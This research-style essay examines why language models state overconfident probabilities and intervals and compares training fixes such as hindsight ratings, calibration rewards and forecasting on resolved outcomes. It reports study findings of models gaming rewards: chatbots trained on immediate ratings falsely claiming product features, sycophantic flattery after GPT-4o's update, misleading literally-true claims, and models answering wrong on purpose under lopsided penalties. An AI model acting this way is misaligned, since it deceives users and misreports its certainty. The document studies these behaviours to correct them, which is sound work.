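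A model that keeps giving the same answer can still produce estimates that allow for other answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys in the role of many different people, and the error was 0.46. When they asked it to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, the error fell to 0.22. The narrowing across OLMo-2's training stages therefore does not show that its stated intervals also became narrower.

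In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) varied only the training method, keeping the data the same. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, on seven sets of benchmark questions. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average gap between the model's token probabilities and its accuracy from 16.3 to 3.4 points. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization made its confidence less reliable.

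This can happen even without a rater who likes confident answers. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model cannot distinguish the cases. A model trained to predict the correct answer should give A a probability of 70%. If it produces A and B in those proportions, it will be right 58% of the time. A model that always produces A will be right 70% of the time, so rewarding correct answers pushes the probability of A towards 100%, and the probability no longer shows how often A is right.

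Supervised fine-tuning does not always improve calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration changed substantially after fine-tuning, sometimes from one pass through the training data to the next. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that the effect of training depends on when researchers measure confidence. With supervised training, confidence remained informative while the model was still reasoning, but with reinforcement learning it was most useful once the reasoning was complete.

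Comparing a base model with its finished version can show that post-training as a whole changed the model's confidence, but not that human ratings caused the change. To test the effect of the ratings, a developer would need to train copies of the same model on the same questions and vary only which answers the raters preferred. Leng and colleagues came closest to this with their corrected rewards, but they measured stated confidence instead of intervals.

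Researchers could make a first comparison with few resources by asking every published version of OLMo-2 for 90% intervals on the same questions and recording the intervals' width and coverage. They would have to show the base model some examples of the format, because it has not learned to follow instructions. Those examples would need to include both narrow and wide ranges, or the base model might copy their width.

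### Guessing, imitation and long reasoning

Ordinary tests of AI models can reward unjustified certainty even when the grader knows the truth immediately. *Wrong with Confidence* cites an argument from Adam Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 75% sure.

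This argument requires neither a delay nor a human rater, so it is an alternative to the timing argument. It is better at explaining why a model answers when it should decline than why its intervals are too narrow. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model gets the same grade for a correct answer whether it adds "90% sure" or "50% sure", so the grade does not directly encourage a false percentage. The effect on ranges depends on the grader's rule, since the model should give the widest possible range if any range containing the truth counts as correct, and no range at all if only a single figure counts.

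*Wrong with Confidence* gives the grading argument some support. The researchers removed essential information from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the five open models tested asked for clarification or declined to answer. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of their guesses were wrong. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained only to maximize its score on such tests would never have asked for clarification, so other parts of training must have had some influence.

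Models may also imitate people, whose ranges are usually too narrow. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, as people do, though reasoning models do so less often. A base model that learned from human text could therefore give narrow ranges before anyone rated its answers. Imitation does not explain why the RLHF version of GPT-3 was more emphatic than the base model, because both learned from human text.

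Long reasoning is less likely to be a general cause. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model may become too certain by following one line of thought, but they did not test this. Qin and Andriushchenko found that more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. In Hobor and colleagues' test, models gave wider intervals when they reasoned more, but coverage did not improve significantly.

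Reasoning can still fail in individual cases. Merrill and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, which included the possibility that hyperinflation "could also stabilize." The model's forecasts followed the trend anyway, and their median values were about seven million times too high.

### Matching words to internal uncertainty

Models often have information about their uncertainty that their answers do not convey by default. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how confident various phrases sounded and used them to turn a model's hedges into numbers. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence that GPT-5-mini conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 points. Telling the model to hedge if it was uncertain reduced the gap to 34 points.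 On two easier sets, the gap fell from 25 to 21 points and from 29 to 23. Fine-tuning a smaller model on suitable examples also improved its hedging.

Some of the remaining error may come from how models put their confidence into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models samples from a probability distribution and asked them to describe it with phrases such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain". The ranking implied by the models' phrases often contradicted the numbers, especially when the models described uncertainty. Giving them the exact figures did not solve the problem.

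The scoring may have made the models' descriptions of uncertainty look worse than they were, because it penalized models that did not use all seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Even the least certain distributions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible speaker might never have called any of them "completely uncertain".

Researchers call a model's statements faithful if they match its internal uncertainty. They usually estimate that uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers agree, a faithful model should say it is about 90% sure.

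Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to do this. The model writes several answers to a question and gives a confidence score for each sentence. The training compares these scores with the agreement between answers and calculates F, the share of sentences with a faithful score. The model also predicts its own F, and the training measures how good that prediction was:

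$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If an answer is more faithful than the average for that question, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of its reward signal by 1 + Z. For example, if 80% of an answer's scores are faithful, the multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 80% and 1.91 if it predicted 50%. Other parts of the reward encourage correct answers and confidence that matches actual accuracy.

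A second language model then replaces the numbers with suitable hedges. Developers can adapt these hedges to different readers without repeating the training. Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, without reducing accuracy. Human judges preferred the resulting expressions of uncertainty to those from the strongest earlier method 96% of the time on average. Both methods expressed uncertainty, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the judges would have preferred an answer without hedges.

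This training can check whether a model is faithful without waiting for a forecast's outcome, which makes it attractive when feedback is slow. But a faithful model can still be badly calibrated. If a model answered "140 to 150 hours" every time and its stated confidence was near 100%, it would be faithful even if the task took 171 hours. Post-training may also distort the measure of internal uncertainty, because it makes a model repeat its most likely answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, so this measure would put its confidence in 42 at 78%, even though it was supposed to pick at random.

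## Training on ratings given after the consequences

Developers can test whether the timing of ratings matters by keeping the rater and questions the same but collecting each rating only after the rater has seen what the answer led to.

An episode at OpenAI suggests why training on later ratings might help. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

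OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Later that year, OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

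The episode does not isolate the effect of timing, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The newsletter Interconnects suggests another explanation: flattery probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan may enjoy praise for it whether they rate the answer immediately or later.

### What the customer expects and what the customer gets

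*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, reports a controlled experiment on feedback timing. After a user acts on a chatbot's advice, a second model, called the world model, simulates the outcome. The rater sees this outcome before judging the advice, so the judgment is a hindsight rating.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of three sets, whose details the customer cannot see. Set A costs $1,860 and has 8K, set B costs $1,010 and its resolution is not specified, and set C costs $1,438 and has 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended set B and wrongly stated that it had 8K, so the customer chose it. The customer would be pleased with the bargain if asked for a rating at this point, but would give a hindsight rating only after learning whether set B met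 the requirement. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended set C.

Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two quantities. The foresight value is the benefit that the user expects after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the benefit that the world model expects from what the user will do. In simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

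Here s is the state of the world, such as which sets have 8K, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from acting on z when the world is in state s. The chatbot can influence the user's beliefs about the world, b, because they depend on z, but the world model's beliefs, w, don't depend on z as long as developers keep the conversation out of that model's prompt. The chatbot can still raise the hindsight value by changing what the user does, but only if the new choice turns out better in the simulation.

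For example, suppose set C is worth 0.7 to the customer, and set B is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not. Under the world model, set B has a 30% chance of having 8K. Honest advice leads the customer to buy set C, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0.7. If the chatbot falsely promises that set B has 8K and the customer believes it, the foresight value rises to 1, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The false promise therefore scores higher than honest advice under immediate ratings but lower under hindsight ratings.

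A separate theorem concerns how far into the future the rater needs to see. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two answers can be off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit falls from 18 at N = 0 to 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. Ratings therefore approach those of someone who has seen everything. The theorem assumes that the rater judges the visible consequences correctly, and it doesn't cover errors in a simulation. It also offers little comfort for long forecasts, since a rater who sees six months of consequences learns nothing about whether a range for next year's inflation was right.

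### Simulated customers and true utility

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, simulated the customers in all the training experiments. It talked to the chatbots, decided what to buy and rated the service. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons in the shopping setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. In each comparison, the simulated customer visited two stores and chose the one with the better service. The researchers tested the trained chatbots on a further 1,200 scenarios.

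The researchers also built settings for restaurant recommendations and online courses. Every product, restaurant or course had eight features, each described favourably, unfavourably or not at all. Customers received limited information about the outcome under "partial hindsight", as real buyers usually do, and complete information under "oracle hindsight".

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting. True utility depends on what customers bought, and a negative value means they ended up worse off. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO scores new answers throughout training. The researchers normalized the satisfaction ratings to compare them with utility.

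| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction but harmful purchases, with satisfaction 1.5 to 1.7 above utility. With hindsight training, both satisfaction and utility were positive, and the gap was only about 0.2. But satisfaction was less than half as high as under immediate ratings, so a company that chose between the chatbots on satisfaction alone would have picked the harmful one.

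PPO with immediate ratings did significantly more damage than DPO. This fits the earlier calculation in which stronger optimization magnifies whatever the raters reward.

The rating form's instruction to give the top score for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information" did not prevent the problem. Most ratings of the PPO-trained chatbot were still fives. Customers could not check accuracy, so asking them to consider it made little difference.

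In the 2026 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues report similar improvements in the restaurant and course settings. They also tested whether the effects carried over to tasks unlike those used in training. The table shows how accurately Llama-3-8B recognized made-up content on HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would be right half the time.

| Material | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
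|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

Training on immediate ratings reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing on two of the three parts. On TrustLLM, another collection of tests, average accuracy on questions about made-up content barely changed with immediate ratings, from 44% to 43%, but rose to 50% with hindsight ratings. Hindsight training also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The benefit of hindsight training carried over more consistently than the harm from immediate ratings.

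### The same people before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the United States. Both versions were trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

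| Measure | Immediate-rating chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. Satisfaction with the immediate-rating chatbot then fell by more than a point. The average drop would probably have been larger, but participants who had bought nothing received no new information. The same people rated the same conversation before and after the outcome, which is close to the test that Teigen's geology experiments lacked. However, the questions differed slightly, because the second asked about long-term satisfaction.

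The participants read replies that the researchers had generated in advance, so the study compared the chatbots on only ten scenarios, no matter how many people rated them. The small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, reflect how reliably people responded to those replies and are weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do in new scenarios. But the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the ten, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

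Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight chatbot, but not for the other chatbot. A customer can judge advice reasonably well on the spot if the adviser describes the products honestly. In terms of the earlier theory, an adviser can reduce δ, the share of the penalty that reaches them, by misleading the listener.

The study took participants about five minutes, so it varied what they knew rather than how long they waited. A delay helps only if people learn something during it, and a customer who waits a month without switching on the television learns nothing more about it. A workshop version of *RLHS* nonetheless credits the improvement to hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback".

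The researchers also checked whether their simulated customer behaved like real ones. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, it always preferred the same store as the human majority, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in eighteen.

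### When the chatbot does not know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, has the result closest to honest uncertainty. It varied what a model trained on immediate ratings knew about the feature a customer wanted. The cheapest item had the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the rest, the model had no information about the feature. The table shows how Llama-3-8B described the feature before and after training.

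| What the model knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Before training, the model usually answered that it did not know whether the item had the feature. After training, it gave that answer less than a tenth of the time and nearly always claimed that the item had the feature. The odds of a false claim rose most where the model had no information, by about 21-fold, compared with 16-fold where it had information that the item lacked the feature. A similar pattern in numerical answers would be worrying, because the quantities a model has the least information about need the widest ranges.

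The training appears to have changed the model's reports more than its internal estimates. Liang and colleagues measured those estimates from the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers, and calculated the index

$$BI = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where r is the correlation between the model's internal probability p that a claim is true and whether it made the claim (y is 1 or 0). The index rose by about 0.29, so claims became less dependent on the internal estimates. This resembles the calculation in which a forecaster keeps a calibrated belief but reports a narrower range because part of the penalty never arrives.

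These results come from comparing a model before and after training on immediate ratings, so they can't show how much of the change later ratings would have prevented. An example from *RLHS* suggests they might have prevented some of it. A customer choosing among three televisions wanted one that could play 3D films, but the cheapest one's listing had no information about 3D. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that the cheapest set's 3D capability was "not specified", and the customer bought a more expensive set that definitely had it.

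In the shopping scenarios, training on immediate ratings increased one kind of caution, vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases". It also increased statements that were literally true but misleading. An AI judge counted these features, and people who tried to identify them agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The result still fits the finding that reward models can give higher scores to vague answers and lower scores to plain admissions of doubt.

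### Outcomes that users do not see or recognize

Hindsight ratings can also reward omissions. In another *RLHS* example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A third cost $584, but its listing had no information on whether the racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that they were. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight wrongly described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the purchase would look successful to a customer who never found out about the $770 model. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which does not show buyers the items they didn't choose.

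Real users sometimes misjudge even the outcomes they experience. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged those that risked giving users false beliefs, replacing their value judgments or making personal decisions for them. Users approved of all three kinds more often than of the average conversation.

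Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases, which makes low ratings almost inevitable and therefore weak evidence of an effect of hindsight. Users who had adopted a false belief still approved more often than average. Some had ended relationships or moved home because of such beliefs, and most continued to hold them. A later rating would not have corrected Claude's answers in those cases, because the users did not recognize the mistake.

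Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt it into such behaviour. Choosing the answers the reward model scored highest barely changed the share of harmful ones. User approval therefore does not necessarily carry over fully into a developer's reward model, but this one did not correct for it either. The researchers suggest training on long-term outcomes for users, among other remedies.

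### Errors in the simulated outcomes

A simulation can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that as long as the world model does not see the conversation, its errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12 with the smaller model, 0.18 with the larger one and −0.71 with immediate ratings, so even a fairly weak simulation removed most of the harm.

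The example with invented television prices suggests why. The false promise about set B earns a better hindsight rating than honest advice only if the world model puts the chance of 8K above 85%. If the true chance were 30% and the world model estimated 60%, honest advice would still get the better rating. Many shopping questions allow this much error because the customer has one clear requirement, which is either met or not.

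But a chatbot can learn to exploit an error in the world model even if it cannot influence the simulation. If the world model wrongly assumed that unlisted features are nearly always present, training would reward the chatbot for promising them. The independence argument rules out manipulation of the simulation, but not this kind of exploitation. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more capable, which is plausible for product features but less certain for events that nobody can predict well.

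They also acknowledge that some decisions have long chains of consequences that a simple query to a world model may miss, and that people value the same outcome differently. A careful buyer and a gambler might rate the same television purchase differently even after seeing the result.

### Would later ratings produce honest ranges?

The shopping experiments measured false claims about products, not the width of intervals. A buyer can discover a false claim from one purchase, but would need many outcomes to judge how often intervals contain the true value. Hindsight ratings might therefore reduce false claims without correcting intervals that are too narrow.

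Ratings given after the consequences could even reward narrow ranges. As with human forecasters, a rater who compares ranges one outcome at a time would choose a narrow, overconfident range over a wider, calibrated one about two-thirds of the time. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of preference training, a model that initially gave both ranges equally often would come to give the narrow one about 1,000 times as often as the wide one.

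A choice between two answers does not show how much better one was, so a large miss still counts as only one lost comparison. Human raters might forgive misses even more readily, as Jørgensen's software professionals did.

Unlike real life, a simulation can quickly produce many outcomes for the same question. A developer could draw 100 possible completion times for a software task and show the rater that "140 to 150 hours" contained 22 of them and "80 to 240 hours" contained 91.

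However, those figures would show how well the ranges match the world model's predictions, and language models' ranges are usually too narrow. If a world model's 90% intervals contain only 65% of real outcomes, its simulated outcomes will be too close together. A chatbot trained until its ranges contained 90% of the simulated outcomes could appear perfectly calibrated in the simulation and still miss about a third of real ones. Developers would have to compare the ranges with recorded results to detect the error.

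## Training on resolved outcomes and scoring rules

Recorded results can also supply the training reward, with no rater involved. The language model outputs a confidence estimate, and a formula scores it against what turned out to be true. This is simplest when the answer is already known, because nobody has to wait for the outcome.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a calibration term to the usual reward for correct answers. The method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

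$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is a proper scoring rule called the Brier score.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.27. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. A model that states its true probability p of being right scores p² on average, so its score is highest when it also chooses the answer most likely to be correct. Leng and colleagues' PPO-C correction does not reward accurate confidence in this way, because it favours stating either 0 or 100%.

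The RLCR reward can also be derived by changing how ordinary tests are scored. A right answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than t sure. The examiner draws t at random after the model states its confidence, and counts the answer only if that confidence exceeds t. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a scheme encourages both honesty and effort. If t is drawn with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones, the average score equals the RLCR reward.

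The RLCR researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
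|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained on correctness alone must have claimed near-certainty almost every time, since its calibration error of 37 points is the gap between 63% accuracy and 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated that gap and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also made confidence more informative. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% after training on correctness alone. Leng and colleagues' corrections left this figure at about 55%, although they used different models and questions.

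The RLCR prompt also includes an instruction to reason about uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward matters more. Adding the instruction to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model without the instruction had an error of 9 points.

### When a wrong answer is the safe choice

The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier score alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the correctness term, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on every set of questions.

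A correctness term that is too weak can also reward deliberate errors, which is a subtler problem. If the Brier penalty counts double, the model scores higher by answering wrong on purpose whenever it is less than 50% sure of its answer. With a logarithmic penalty of the standard size, the threshold is about 65%. The table shows the effect on the questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
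|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Some of the trained models responded to hard questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a bad guess, but the models also did this on questions they could have answered.

Proper rules also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. If the true chance is 60%, the Brier score penalizes a stated 80% and a stated 40% equally. Another of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives a stated probability q a score of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating 60% still earns the highest expected reward, but the expected loss from stating 80% is about twice the loss from stating 40%. Models trained with rewards of this kind were generally less overconfident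 than models trained with rewards that penalize underconfidence more. Developers could use such a rule to offset a known bias towards confidence, though it may reduce accuracy. On the easy problems in one mathematics set, this reward cut accuracy from 53% to 33%.

### Past events as practice forecasts

A forecast can't be scored when the model makes it because the outcome isn't known yet. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoid the wait by training on questions that have already resolved and hiding the outcomes from the model. Their software freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and writes a yes-or-no question about something due to resolve later. The model reads only articles from before the cutoff, reasons about them and gives a probability. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later articles and records whether the event occurred.

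The reward is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it does not. The model makes four forecasts for each question, and training strengthens the reasoning behind those that score above the group's average. Because the questions have already resolved, the model can learn from thousands of forecasts without waiting weeks for the outcomes. Unlike the hindsight ratings in *RLHS*, this feedback comes from real events, so it is not affected by errors in a simulation.

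The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested it on 500 later questions generated the same way and on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Lower numbers are better in both kinds of column.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error |
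|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 21.8 | 0.243 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 22.9 | 0.248 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 19.1 | 0.226 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 10.4 | 0.198 | 6.0 |

The original model's forecasts were hardly better than answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. After training, the model outperformed one seven times its size. The improvement on Metaculus questions is the more convincing result, because the researchers' software did not write them.

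All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generates this kind of training data, so the company has a commercial interest in the method. It published the data and the trained model, so others can check the results.

### Why equally honest rules train different forecasters

The log and Brier scores both give the best expected reward for an honest probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers worked with the forecasting experts Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock to compare five such rules. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on the same 7,076 news questions and tested them on 965 others. One question, with a cutoff of 15 January 2026, was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March.

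Two of the rules come from a family called beta scores. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%. The ranking column shows how often the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ranking | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
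| None | 0.186 | 11.0 | 72.5% | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 4.3 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 | 73.7% | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved calibration, but the models ranked events only slightly better. The models evidently learned more about how to report probabilities than about which events were likely.

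Under each of these scoring rules, the true probability gets the best expected score, but the rules penalize errors differently. Suppose one event has a true chance of 5% and the model says 1%, while another has a true chance of 50% and the model says 54%. Both forecasts are off by four points, and the Brier score penalizes them equally. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the error is about 13 times as large for the first forecast. Beta(8,8) scores 1% and 5% almost the same, so training on it does little to correct that error. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, which makes low probabilities especially important in this data.

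These differences would disappear if training reached the ideal forecast for every question, but it stopped long before that. The models trained for 200 steps of 32 questions each, less than one pass through the data. For each question, they could learn only from the gaps between eight sampled forecasts, scored against a single outcome. The scoring rule determines which of those gaps produce a large change in the model.

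Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each improvement into the parts due to less bias, more information and less noise. Training with the Brier score mainly added information, while training with the log score did more to reduce noise, the random variation between forecasts. This contrast held when they repeated both runs with three random seeds, but small differences in overall performance did not. The log-trained and Brier-trained models had Brier scores of 0.1653 and 0.1648, which are too close to rank them. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so some used more reasoning than others.

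Calibration error alone would be a poor way to choose between these rewards. In the training data, 27% of the events happened. A forecaster who answered 27% to every test question would have a calibration error of only 1.5 points, lower than any trained model's, but a Brier score of 0.204, worse than even the untrained model's.

### Searching for evidence and revising a forecast

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to look for evidence and update its forecasts as news arrives, as human forecasters do. The model returns to the same question on several dates before the outcome, each time searching only articles published by then and giving a probability for each possible outcome. The eventual result determines the score for each forecast, so one event provides several training examples.

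The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 events on the prediction market Polymarket. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. These Brier scores add up the errors on every outcome, so they are not comparable with the ones above. A version trained on one date per event had a Brier score of 0.668. The extra dates helped most when the outcome was more than two weeks away, though part of the benefit may come from the almost fourfold increase in training cases.

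The trained model still did worse than the crowd. Before training, the probability it gave the actual outcome was typically about half the crowd's, and afterwards it was about two-thirds. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not help, perhaps because training never rewarded a note for improving a later forecast.

Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles to find out where the improvement came from. About four-fifths of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and the rest from finding better evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let a model search for itself while training it with a Brier reward on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

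GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation to put all questions on the same scale. This division can bring overconfidence back even when the outcome is known and the scoring rule is proper.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts are 75% and 85%. If the event happens, the 85% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 75% forecast is better by 0.16. The first outcome is four times as likely, but its difference is a quarter of the size, so the two cancel out and the forecasts stay centred on 80%. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast still scores better four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

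Human listeners make the same error when they count how often each adviser scored better and ignore the size of the difference. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts too sharp and steadily worsened their scores, but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely occurred. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline in scores. Both Lightning Rod studies omit the division by the standard deviation.

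### Marking the reasoning before the outcome arrives

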